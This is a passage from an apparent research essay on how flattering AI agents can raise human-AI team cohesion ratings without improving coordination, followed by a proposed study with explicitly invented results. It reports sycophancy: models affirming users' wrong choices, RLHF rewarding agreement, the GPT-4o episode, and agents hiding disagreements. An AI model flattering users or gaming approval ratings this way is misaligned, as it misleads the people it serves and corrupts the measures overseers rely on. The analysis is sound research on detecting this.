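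Small samples also make correlations hard to estimate. If a study of 33 teams finds a correlation of 0.30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.58, so there may be no link or a strong one. A researcher needs about 85 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30, and about 194 for one of 0.20. Unreliable measures increase the number of teams needed. Detecting a correlation of 0.50 takes about 30 teams, but more than 75 if measurement error reduces it to 0.32. These figures count teams, not people, because members of the same team share a single result.

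Many experiments also end before a team has time to develop. Mullen and Copper found a stronger link between cohesion and performance in real groups than in groups created for an experiment. Strangers who have worked together for 18 minutes can say whether they enjoyed it, but they have had few chances to help each other or get over a disagreement.

The five-week study *Out of sync* shows that ratings from a single session can be misleading. Nine of its student teams had an agent that challenged quick agreement, and eight had one that encouraged quieter members to contribute. Students rated the encouraging agent as less helpful throughout. After the first session, teams with that agent also rated their collaboration, such as how well members built on each other's ideas, lower than the other teams did, but by the end they rated it higher.

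This result is tentative too. The collaboration score had only three items, with an alpha of 0.64. The researchers also changed both agents after the first session, which may have improved the encouraging one more than the other. Still, the result suggests that people's opinion of an AI and their opinion of the team's collaboration can develop separately.

Finally, reported team feeling can matter even if it doesn't predict today's results. If the analysts rank the suppliers perfectly but can't stand working with each other or the agent, their low cohesion score is correct. It may predict who asks for a transfer next month better than it predicts the quality of the ranking.

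### Task cohesion, social cohesion and identification

Task cohesion is the measure most likely to track what teams do. Both of the main meta-analyses link it to performance in human teams, and there are good reasons to expect a stronger link with behaviour than with outcomes. But the link is too weak for a questionnaire to replace a log, and researchers have hardly tested it in mixed teams. The Hanabi studies are only a rough guide because participants rated a partner, not their own commitment to a shared goal. In the larger study, excluding the random partner, the teamwork rating accounted for only about 4% of the variance in scores (a correlation of 0.20). A high task cohesion score is a reason to expect effort, but it isn't evidence that the right information reached the right person in time.

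Measuring social cohesion is a poor substitute for measuring coordination. The meta-analyses disagree about whether social cohesion is independently linked to performance, and in a mixed team it may rise because the people have united against an irritating AI. It is still worth measuring to find out whether colleagues get on, or whether an agent has reduced contact between them. A fall in social cohesion could be a serious problem even if results improve.

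Identification has the least evidence linking it to coordination and results. Pride in the group, a related measure, has the same mixed record as social cohesion in the meta-analyses. In Georganta and Ulfert's experiment with pairs, people identified less with the team when they believed their partner was an AI, but their task performance did not differ significantly. The mountain-rescue study links belonging to how people talk to each other but does not show that this improves decisions. For now, an identification score should be used to support claims about whether people feel part of the team, and claims about coordination should be based on a record of what the team did.

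## How agreeable and flattering agents can raise team ratings

How people feel about their team is only loosely related to how well it coordinates, so an agent could raise a team's ratings by making people feel good without helping them work together. Suppose one of the two analysts wants to rank the cheapest supplier first, although its last three deliveries were late. A sycophantic agent praises her judgement and lists more reasons to choose that supplier. A friendly but honest agent thanks her for checking the prices and then mentions the late deliveries. She may enjoy working with either agent, but only the honest one gives her information she needs.

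Sycophancy includes flattery, which is praise that the work doesn't deserve, and excessive agreement, which means changing or holding back an assessment to match what someone already thinks. An agent can be warm, meaning friendly in tone, without doing either.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies at a time and pick the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score, and the developer trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly. If people tend to pick replies that agree with them, the reward model will give those replies higher scores and the chatbot will learn to agree.

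Even a slight preference can have a large effect. The usual model of such comparisons gives the chance that people pick reply A over reply B as:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If people pick the agreeing reply 55% of the time, its reward is about 0.20 higher than the other reply's. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^(0.20/*β*), where *β* sets how closely the chatbot must stick to its original behaviour. If *β* is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a chatbot that used to agree with mistaken users 20% of the time would do so about 65% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative. The same process would reduce sycophancy if people preferred to be corrected.

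*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how biased comparisons lead to a biased reward, which then affects the model's behaviour. Earlier studies had found that some kinds of sycophancy increased after RLHF, but most of that evidence was observational. It was often unclear whether the reward, the training algorithm or both were responsible.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It explained that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

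Some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly off, but users rated it well in trials comparing it with the old version. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, reports that these ratings persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. An employer who judges an agent by its team's ratings could make the same mistake.

### How sycophantic current models are

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also affirmed 51% of posters whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and 47% of statements about harmful actions such as forging a signature.

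The 49% figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, which would mean that the models affirmed people more than twice as often as other people did. On general advice questions, people affirmed the asker's action 39% of the time, and a chart reproduced by the news site The Decoder shows the 11 models between 38 and 55 percentage points above that.

The most recent broad measurement is in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including models available in September 2026. Each message described one of 30 decisions, such as how much money to give to a stranger, and said which way the user was leaning. Another AI model then counted the arguments for and against that leaning in each reply.

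Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. The estimated change after 2024 was −0.24 percentage points a year, which was not significant. Newer models are therefore still sycophantic by this measure, but they don't seem to be getting worse.

The trend is less certain for two reasons. The model that counted the arguments was retired, so a newer one, which may count differently, rated all the models added after April 2026. The researchers also counted replies with no argument on either side, about 27% of the total, as balanced. The test covers only the first reply to one person, so it doesn't show how a model behaves when two colleagues disagree in front of it.

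### Trust in a flattering adviser

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which most people would think they were in the wrong, then read one reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The sycophantic replies endorsed what the participant had done, and the others disapproved.

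The table gives the estimated effect of sycophantic replies on ratings from 1 to 7.

| | First imagined dispute | Second imagined dispute | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
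| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who received sycophantic replies were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, but they trusted the adviser more. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. A warm, humanlike style made no significant difference to people's judgements, so the content of the replies mattered more than the tone.

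Participants gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to make peace, which is a serious problem for anyone who rates agents by asking people about them. Repairing relationships is part of working in a team. After talking to the agent, an analyst who has quarrelled with her colleague over a price could feel vindicated, trust the agent more and leave the quarrel unresolved.

The experiments had no neutral adviser, so the differences in trust could come from people liking the praise, disliking the criticism or both. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also asked people how close the adviser seemed to them, which is similar to a cohesion question, but the main article gives no result for it.

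In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic AI or a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Those with the sycophantic AI reported more emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations), more support for their self-esteem (0.73) and more certainty (0.39). They did not report significantly more practical advice or new perspectives (0.07).

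This pattern suggests that flattery will affect items about feeling valued and understood more than items about receiving useful information. It may affect other items too, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also thought the sycophantic adviser was more capable.

Flattery may also affect how people feel about each other. Ibrahim and colleagues put 1,364 people in four groups for three weeks, three of which regularly discussed personal topics with an AI. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. The gap between how well they felt understood by the AI and by people had also nearly closed.

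If the same thing happened at work, an agent could raise people's ratings of itself while lowering their ratings of their colleagues. Their answers to a question about "my team" might then stay the same. This is an inference, because the participants were asking for personal advice and had no shared task.

### Supportive and contrarian teammates

The closest test in teams is the experiment in *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration*, by Lixiang Yan and colleagues, with 905 people in 572 groups of three. Some groups were all human, and others had one or two AI members with ordinary names. The researchers did not tell participants that AI might be present. Participants did not recognise most of the AI members, so they were mostly rating what they thought were people.

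Participants did a task alone, discussed it in a group chat for ten minutes, then did it alone again. Depending on the group, they ranked items for surviving a winter crash, decided what a self-driving car should do in a moral dilemma, or invented a film plot. The supportive agents encouraged others, affirmed their contributions and helped the group agree. The contrarian agents questioned assumptions and argued for alternatives. The researchers told both kinds of agent to stay constructive and keep to the task.

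The table compares teams of two people and one agent with all-human teams, in standard deviations.

| | Supportive agent | Contrarian agent |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.67 |
| Satisfaction with teamwork | Not significant | −0.41 (not significant) |
| Discussion quality, judged by raters | +0.59 | −0.86 |
| Individual improvement on the survival task | Not significant | +0.85 |

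People felt less safe in teams with a contrarian agent, and raters thought the discussion was worse. But on the survival task, which has an expert solution, people in these teams improved their own rankings more than people in all-human teams did. An employer who chose an agent by how safe people felt would have rejected the one that helped them most on that task. On the other two tasks, no agent significantly affected individual improvement.

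The supportive agent improved the discussion, so friendly or agreeable messages are not always a fault. Encouragement can bring out ideas that people would otherwise keep to themselves. But raters scored the group's chat, so some of the improvement may come from the agent's own messages. Raters also gave lower scores to discussions in which agents used fewer positive words. This could be because friendliness helps people talk or because raters prefer friendly conversations.

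The experiment doesn't show how sycophancy affects a team. The supportive agents used a warm tone, offered affirmation and pushed for consensus, but the researchers did not instruct them to endorse wrong answers. A fair test would compare a warm agent that points out mistakes with one that doesn't.

The supportive agent raised people's ratings surprisingly little. Most of the 0.82 gap in psychological safety between the two kinds of agent arose because the contrarian one lowered ratings. Flattering agents may therefore score well mainly because they avoid the lower ratings that come with disagreeing. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), a companion study, also found that a contrarian AI lowered psychological safety, while a supportive one did not raise it above the level in all-human groups. Neither AI significantly changed creative performance.

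Satisfaction scores may have had no room to rise. The average item scored between 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5. In film-plot teams with one supportive agent, the upper quartile of the total score was 50, the maximum for the ten items in the published list. At least a quarter of those people must have given every item the top mark, so a flattering agent could not have raised their scores.

The published estimates for safety and discussion quality may describe only one of the three tasks. They have about 65 degrees of freedom, which is closer to the number of groups compared in one task than in all three. If they do describe one task, the average effect across tasks could be larger or smaller.

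### When agreement looks insincere

People sometimes notice that an AI is trying to please them. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. A chatbot was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and it either adapted its opinion to the person's or kept presenting both sides. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed, from 1 to 7:

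| | Adapted its opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary tone | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Adapting its opinion to the user's made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic, but made a neutral-toned one seem more authentic. People may read either compliments or agreement alone as sincere but become suspicious when they get both.

Sun and Wang conclude that compliments combined with agreement lower trust. Their evidence is indirect. In their statistical model, the chatbot's behaviour affected authenticity, which was related to trust. Compliments also made the chatbot seem more like a social presence, which was associated with more trust. The difference in tone was small. When participants rated how complimentary the chatbots were, the complimentary ones scored 4.97 and the neutral ones 4.81, so stronger flattery might have had a different effect.

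A chatbot that adapts to its user's views while keeping a neutral tone is a bigger concern for someone measuring a team than one that flatters openly. Gushing praise is easy to spot in a transcript and may put people off. An agent that calmly finds reasons for whatever the analyst already believes could seem sincere to her and professional to a reviewer.

People can also lose trust in an AI when it agrees with something they can see is false. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) describes a study of 100 people, some of whom used a model that put agreement ahead of facts. Those who used this model relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less after the task than before, by their own report. Cheng and colleagues' experiments involved judgements about who was in the right, with no answer to check. Flattery may therefore be less likely to lower an agent's ratings in work where mistakes are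 discovered slowly, such as predicting whether a supplier will deliver on time next year.

### Sycophantic advice can still be useful

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with 1,510 people shows that sycophantic advice doesn't always push people further towards what they already wanted. Each participant faced ten of 30 decisions, which ranged from investing money to estimating a tax bill. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly gave them no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI or a chat with an AI told to help them feel confident in their leaning, and they made their final choice.

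The ordinary AI was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, and the figure for the more sycophantic AI was 77%. The researchers then compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions:

| | Gap between the two groups (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| No chat | 1.03 |
| Ordinary AI | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic AI | 1.00 |

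The ordinary AI brought the two groups closer together, so on average it moved people away from their first leanings. It also improved their accuracy on questions with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the AI to push the groups apart.

The likely explanation is that a biased reply can still contain useful information. If 38% of the arguments oppose a person's leaning, some may be new to her. People may also correct for the bias. An analyst who knows that the agent praises every supplier will treat mild praise as neutral. She can do this only if she knows how much the agent normally flatters, which may be why extra sycophancy removed most of the benefit.

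Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already sycophantic AI with a more sycophantic one. Participants rated the more sycophantic AI as slightly less useful (by 0.07 points) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03 points). The choice of comparison may explain why this seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues. Ibrahim and colleagues found that 54.6% of 500 people chose a sycophantic AI over neutral and challenging ones. People may like some validation without wanting an unlimited amount, and they may want more of it when discussing a quarrel than when working out a tax bill.

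An agreeable agent may therefore earn a high rating by giving useful advice in a pleasant way, so the rating doesn't prove that the team is doing badly. But everyone in this experiment decided alone. Members of a team also need to know what the others think, so the agent's effect on each person's choice is only part of its effect on the team.

An agent that talks to each member privately could make this worse. Suppose one analyst prefers the cheapest supplier and the other prefers the most reliable one. If the agent privately tells each of them that her choice is sound, both may report that the team is united without knowing that they disagree. In a shared channel, the disagreement would be harder to hide, because the agent would have to take a side, set out both cases or say something vague. No study seems to have tested this. A researcher who logs only the shared channel would miss the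 private reassurances.

### Which questions flattery could raise

No published experiment seems to have varied how sycophantic an agent is and measured cohesion or identification in a team. The closest studies did only part of this. The experiment with undisclosed agents varied support and opposition but measured psychological safety and satisfaction rather than cohesion or identification. Mutzner and colleagues asked about cohesion in groups but varied only whether a bot was labelled as a person or an AI. The other experiments on sycophancy involved one person at a time.

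The risks in the table below are therefore inferences from those studies and from the wording of the items. "Raise" means increasing the score without improving coordination. The analyst's answer may still be sincere, because praise can make someone happier to be on a team.

| Item | How flattery could raise the score | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent supported me" | The agent takes her side | High |
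| "The agent and I were a team" | The agent makes her feel understood | High |
| Overlapping circles for herself and the agent | Praise makes the agent seem closer | High |
| "I am happy to be part of this group" | Praise makes the session more pleasant | High |
| "Our team is united in trying to reach its goals for performance" | The agent hides or smooths over disagreements | High |
| "I see myself as part of this group" | The agent makes her contribution seem important | Medium |
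| "I am unhappy with the level of shared awareness within my team" (agreement lowers the score) | The agent assures her that everyone is up to date | Medium |
| Members have a lot in common with each other | The agent repeats her opinions | Medium |
| "I identify with my group" | Repeated praise makes membership more attractive | Low after one session |
| "I supported the agent" | Little effect, since the item is about her own behaviour | Low |
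| "Our team would like to spend time together outside of work hours" | Little effect, and the score could fall | Low |

The evidence that agreeable agents raise ratings is strongest for items about the agent itself. In Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, sycophantic AI made people feel more supported and better understood. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that people felt closer to an AI when it was warmer or more competent. Warmth alone can therefore raise a closeness rating. That rating could accurately describe how the analyst feels about the agent, but it would be weak evidence of whether the agent's notes arrived on time.

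The item about being united is risky for a different reason. Members can judge unity only from what they see, and an agent that never contradicts anyone removes some of the most visible signs of disunity. Such an agent can therefore raise the score even though the item covers the whole team and appears to measure coordination. A team that argues about late deliveries and then corrects its ranking might score lower than one that never discovers the problem.

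The effect on items about belonging and identification is harder to predict. Feeling valued is probably part of feeling that one belongs, and sycophantic AI raised people's sense of being valued. But the supportive agents in the undisclosed-agent experiment did not significantly raise psychological safety, even though one of its seven items is about whether the team values one's skills. A team's importance to someone's identity should change more slowly than her mood, so a jump in that score after twenty minutes would be suspect.

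Flattery is least likely to raise scores on "I supported the agent", since people's ratings of their own support hardly changed from one partner to another in the Hanabi study in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*. Scores on the item about free time might even fall if people start to find their colleagues less understanding than the agent, so a researcher shouldn't average that item with items that flattery raises.

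Even a small effect could mislead. In Savela and colleagues' imagined teams, replacing one person with a robot lowered identification by about 0.2 points out of 7. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, sycophancy raised trust by more than 0.4 points compared with disapproval. If flattery raised identification by half as much, it would hide a 0.2-point drop. A researcher might then report that adding an AI did not harm the team, when the result depended on the agent's flattery.

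### Tuning an agent on team ratings

A company that collects team ratings will be tempted to use them to improve its agent. It could reward the model for high scores, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings, or try several sets of instructions and keep the one that teams rate highest. Either way, the company would be optimizing the agent to raise the same ratings it uses as a measurement.

Suppose the company tries three versions of the supplier agent, with these invented results:

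| | Plain | Warm and honest | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cohesion (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Analysts' mistakes that the agent points out | 80% | 80% | 35% |

If the company looks only at cohesion, it will choose the flattering version, even though the warm and honest one gains most of the same benefit and still points out mistakes.

Luck can also inflate the winning version's rating. Suppose the company tries ten equally good versions, and each version's average rating has a standard error of 0.2 points. The highest-scoring version will appear about 0.3 points better than it is. If the company repeats this every month and keeps the winner each time, its records will show a series of improvements that may not exist. It should test the chosen version again with new teams.

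No one seems to have published a study of an agent tuned on cohesion or identification scores, so the effects can only be inferred. The GPT-4o episode suggests that they could be bad, since tuning on short-term approval helped produce a model that OpenAI had to withdraw within days. The undisclosed-agent experiment suggests a less obvious failure, in which tuning on psychological safety scores would tend to remove agents that challenge people, including one that helped them improve on a task with a right answer.

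Two findings also suggest that the process would stop short of extreme flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants slightly preferred the less sycophantic AI, and that the models they tested had not become more sycophantic since 2024. But if people penalise obvious flattery, tuning may favour a less obvious kind. In Sun and Wang's experiment, the chatbot seemed most authentic when it adopted people's opinions in a neutral tone. A company that checked its tuned agent only for excessive compliments would miss this behaviour.

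The rating question used to tune an agent also affects which behavior is rewarded. Tuning on "The agent supported me" rewards pleasing one person at a time, while tuning on a whole-team score also rewards hiding disagreements. Asking people about each other, for example how united they feel with each human colleague, would make direct flattery less effective, but an agent could still raise those scores by passing on made-up compliments between colleagues.

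A safer approach is to choose between versions by what the teams do, such as how many mistakes they catch and how long a correction takes to reach the person who needs it. The company can then use team ratings as a minimum standard and reject a version that people can't stand working with. Once a version passes, a higher cohesion score shouldn't count in its favour unless the team's work also improves.

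## Running and scoring a study that can detect inflated ratings

To find out whether flattery inflates team ratings, a researcher has to vary the flattery and measure both how united people feel and how well they coordinate. The study described here is invented, and so are all its results. It uses the supplier task with a third analyst, so each team has three people and one AI agent. The researcher randomly assigns 160 teams to four conditions, with 40 teams in each:

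| | Plain agent | Flattering agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate agent** | Reports its facts correctly | Reports the same facts and adds praise |
| **Error-prone agent** | Gets four facts wrong | Gets the same four facts wrong and adds praise |

The flattering agent tells members that their questions are excellent and their preferences sound, whether or not they are. The plain agent sends the same facts at the same moments, adding neutral filler to match the length of the flattering agent's messages. A real sycophantic agent might also hide bad news, but the flattering agent in this study doesn't. If it did, its teams would have less information, and the researcher couldn't tell whether the praise or the missing facts had caused any difference between the teams.

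Before the main study, a few outsiders should read sample messages to check that the flattery is noticeable.

### A task with a right answer

The team needs a task that no member can solve alone. Psychologists often use a "hidden profile", in which the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong answer. The team can find the right answer only by combining those facts with others that are each known to just one member.

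Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, gave such a task to 215 students in 81 teams. Each team acted as an airline committee choosing one of four pilots, with ten facts about each. The best pilot had seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good points and six bad ones. But the 16 facts given to everyone included all three of the best pilot's bad points, only one of the good ones, and nothing bad about the others. The researchers divided the other 24 facts among the team members.

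Participants had ten minutes to memorise their facts and then privately named a favourite candidate. Each team then discussed the candidates for up to 30 minutes. Some teams could also consult "Alex", a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, which had either all the facts or only one member's share.

| | Three people, no AI | Three people, AI with all the facts | Two people, AI with one member's share |
|---|---|---|---|
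| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Unshared facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.47 | 3.21 |

Teams whose AI had only one member's share of the facts mentioned many more unshared facts than all-human teams, but they chose the best candidate no more often. Both kinds of team did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Teams can mention a fact without using it, so a study should measure both. In all eight of the successful teams with this AI, at least one person had preferred the best candidate before the discussion. Without a record of those private preferences, a researcher might have given the discussion too much credit.

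The experiment is a good model for the task, but it doesn't show how flattery affects a team because Zercher and colleagues did not vary it. They also measured trust in the AI but not cohesion. Teams whose AI had one member's share also had one person fewer, so some of the differences may come from team size.

The invented study keeps three people in every team. All four members receive the same 16 facts about four suppliers, and each receives six more that nobody else has. Supplier A is the best, with seven good points to four for each of the others. The error-prone agent misreports four of its own six facts, which makes Supplier B appear to lead A by six good points to five. Anyone can open the original records in about a minute, so a team with an error-prone agent can still find the right answer.

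The researcher measures coordination from the log. Eighteen facts are each known to only one of the three people. The coordination score is the percentage of these facts that the person who knows them mentions and another person takes up before the team decides.

### Who answers, about whom and when

The three people answer privately, on screens the AI agent can't read. After reading instructions that name all four members, they rate the whole team from 1 to 7 on the four task items of the ten-item work scale. They then answer the item about being united twice more, once about the other two people and once about the agent. Finally, they respond to "I identify with this team". Every item has a "does not apply" option.

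The separate questions help show whom a rating of "the team" describes. *Identifying the structure of within‐team variance in ratings of team constructs* reports that team conflict may involve only two members or a subgroup, and that people's general rating habits can affect their answers.

The timing matters as much as the wording. Asiala and McCarthy found that researchers wanted surveys both before and after a team performs. Strangers can't say how united they are before they have worked together, so the first survey should cover their attitudes to AI and the supplier each of them prefers. The researcher then asks about the team twice:

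1. **After the team has chosen, but before it learns the result.** Members rate the team and estimate the chance that they chose the right supplier.
2. **After the team learns the result.** Members rate the team again.

The verdict should be based on the first ratings, because the second ones also reflect people's pleasure or disappointment at the result. The change between them is still informative. Suppose that among teams that chose wrongly, cohesion falls from 5.5 to 4.6 with a flattering agent and from 4.4 to 4.1 with a plain one. That would suggest that the flattered teams' sense of unity depended more on believing they were doing well. It is only a clue, since teams that start higher also have further to fall.

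The estimates of success show whether people know how well they did. Breugst, Patzelt and colleagues gave 52 student teams a decision task and compared their performance with their own assessments of it. The relationship between the two depended on how much personal conflict the team had. An agent that smooths over quarrels could change how well members judge their own work, so the researcher should ask about conflict too.

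### Why the AI's answers stay out of the average

An AI agent will fill in a cohesion questionnaire if asked, but its answers should not count towards the team's score. *Data Aggregation in Team Research* (Nijstad, Homan and colleagues, 2025) treats cohesion as something that members experience in a similar way. Averaging their ratings makes sense only if each respondent can give valid information about the team's cohesion. A human member can report how united the team felt to her, but nobody has shown that an agent's rating reflects anything comparable.

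The researcher wrote the agent's instructions, so its answers partly reflect the experimental condition. Suppose two teams each have three people and one agent, and all the people answer 5. If the plain agent answers 5 and the flattering one answers 7, the team averages are 5.0 and 5.5, even though the people in both teams gave the same answers.

### Do the members agree?

Before averaging the three people's answers, the researcher checks whether they describe the same team. The usual measure is the within-team agreement index, *r*wg, which James, Demaree and Wolf (1984), in *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias*, developed for several judges rating one target. For a single item it is:

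*r*wg = 1 − *s*² / *σ*²

Here *s*² is the variance of the members' answers, and *σ*² is the variance expected if they chose at random. For an item with *A* possible answers, *σ*² is (*A*² − 1)/12, which is 4 on a seven-point item.

If the analysts answer 6, 6 and 5, their average is 5.67, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.67. Dividing by 2 (one less than the number of people) gives a variance of 0.33. The index is 1 − 0.33/4, or about 0.92, so the average describes the team well.

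In another team, the answers are 7, 6 and 2. The variance is 7, well above the chance value of 4, and the index is −0.75. The researcher should not report the average of 5 as the team's cohesion, because it would hide that one person had a very different experience.

Many researchers change negative values to 0. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, points out that this discards information, because a negative value can reveal a split team. Perhaps the analyst who answered 2 knew that Supplier B was unreliable, and the others ignored her after the agent praised their choice.

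Nijstad and colleagues advise against simply dropping teams like this. In an experiment, dropping them could also bias the result, because if flattery divides teams, excluding the divided ones removes some evidence of the harm the study is meant to detect. The researcher should keep these teams' logs and individual ratings, report how many such teams each condition has, and compare the conditions using individual answers as well as team averages.

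People often treat an agreement score of 0.70 as the minimum for averaging team members' ratings, but O'Neill traces this figure to little more than a phone call. Small teams can also easily reach it by chance. Three people answering a seven-point item at random will do so about 21% of the time.

Longer questionnaires make agreement look better too, because the multi-item version of the index rises with the number of items. If the average variance is 3, the index is 0.25 for one item but 0.57 for four. The researcher should therefore report the variance for each item as well.

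Flattery alone can raise the agreement index, because praise that pushes everyone's answers towards 7 leaves them less room to differ. Another index, *a*wg, adjusts for this but needs at least six people on a seven-point item. With three people, the best the researcher can do is report agreement alongside the average and not treat high agreement as proof that a high rating is deserved.

### Do the teams differ?

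High agreement can also be misleading. Woehr, Loignon and colleagues (2015), in *Justifying Aggregation with Consensus-Based Constructs*, randomly grouped people who had not rated the same team into "pseudo teams" and found that commonly accepted values of *r*wg can sometimes reflect "pseudo-agreement". If nearly everyone in the study answers 5 or 6, any three people will seem to agree, even if they have never met.

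Intraclass correlations help to detect inflated ratings by comparing teams. ICC(1) is the share of the variation in people's answers that is associated with their team. If it is 0, teammates' answers are no more alike than those of people from different teams. ICC(2) is how reliably team averages distinguish teams, and it rises with the number of people who answer in each team.

Both intraclass correlations are low if teammates disagree or if all the teams give similar answers. If the three members of every team answered 6, 6 and 5, they would agree closely, but their answers would not distinguish one team from another. A low intraclass correlation therefore doesn't prove that the questionnaire has failed, and it is worth checking the agreement index as well.

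In a sample of published team studies, Nijstad and colleagues found an average ICC(1) of 0.25 and an average ICC(2) of 0.58. With an ICC(1) of 0.25, the expected ICC(2) is only 0.50 for teams of three and 0.40 for teams of two. Teams of three would need an ICC(1) of about 0.44 to reach the common ICC(2) target of 0.70, so requiring that target would rule out most studies of small teams.

A study can detect team-level relationships without a high ICC(2), as Bliese and colleagues (2018) show, but a low value means that the researcher needs more teams. She should also calculate both figures within each condition, because if flattery raises all the ratings in half the teams, analysing all 160 teams together will make teammates look more alike than they are.

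One analyst can identify with the team while another does not, and both can be right about themselves. The researcher should therefore analyse identification at the individual level, with a multilevel model that accounts for who was in which team, instead of requiring teammates' answers to agree.

### Reading the results

Suppose the study produces these invented results. The cohesion ratings come from before the teams learned whether they had chosen correctly.

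| | Accurate, plain | Accurate, flattering | Error-prone, plain | Error-prone, flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cohesion (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Average coordination score | 70% | 69% | 60% | 50% |
| Teams choosing the right supplier | 26 of 40 | 25 of 40 | 17 of 40 | 10 of 40 |

With plain agents, cohesion is a reasonable guide to the team's work. Teams with the accurate agent rate their cohesion 0.5 points higher than teams with the error-prone agent, share and use more of what they know, and choose correctly more often. With flattering agents, the gap in cohesion shrinks to 0.1 points even though the gap in coordination grows from 10 to 19 percentage points, so the questionnaire is almost useless for telling a good agent from a bad one. Teams with the error-prone flattering agent choose no better than guessing, yet they feel more united than teams with the accurate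 plain agent.

The researcher has to consider chance before concluding that flattery inflated the ratings. Suppose team averages for cohesion have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and coordination scores have one of 18 percentage points. The coordination figure is plausible because the percentage of unshared facts that Zercher and colleagues' teams mentioned had standard deviations of 16 to 23 points. With 40 teams in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two conditions is then about ±0.4 points for cohesion and ±8 percentage points for coordination.

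The researcher should also decide in advance what improvement in coordination would be large enough to matter, for example 5 percentage points. The same rise in cohesion can then lead to three different verdicts:

| Effect of flattery on cohesion | Effect of flattery on coordination | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| +0.6 (0.2 to 1.0) | −10 (−18 to −2) | Inflated: people feel more united but coordinate worse |
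| +0.6 (0.2 to 1.0) | +12 (4 to 20) | At least partly earned: people also coordinate better |
| +0.6 (0.2 to 1.0) | +2 (−6 to 10) | Unsettled: coordination may have improved, worsened or stayed the same |

The earned pattern could occur if praise encouraged a shy analyst to share what she knew. The pattern wouldn't prove that she deserved the praise, or that all of the rise in cohesion came from better teamwork. Ratings can be inflated even if coordination doesn't fall. The study only has to show that cohesion rose and rule out a meaningful improvement in coordination.

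In the invented results, flattery by error-prone agents clearly inflates ratings, raising cohesion ratings by 1.0 while lowering coordination by 10 points. The result for accurate agents is less clear. Flattery raises cohesion ratings by 0.6 and changes coordination by −1 point, with an interval from −9 to 7. An improvement of 5 points is therefore still possible, but the data don't show that flattery by an accurate agent is harmless. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side would take around 100 teams in each condition.

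Averaged over both kinds of agent, flattery raised cohesion ratings by 0.8 and changed coordination by −5.5 points, with an interval from about −11 to 0, which rules out an improvement of 5 points. Flattery therefore inflated the ratings overall, most clearly when the agent made mistakes.

### A planted mistake and blind raters

The researcher can add a direct test of whether people correct the agent. Twelve minutes into the discussion, the agent in every condition says that Supplier D has a spare lorry, although one analyst has read that it doesn't. The mistake can't change which supplier is best, so the accurate agents are still accurate about everything that affects the choice. The log records whether the analyst corrects the agent, how long she takes and whether the others accept the correction.

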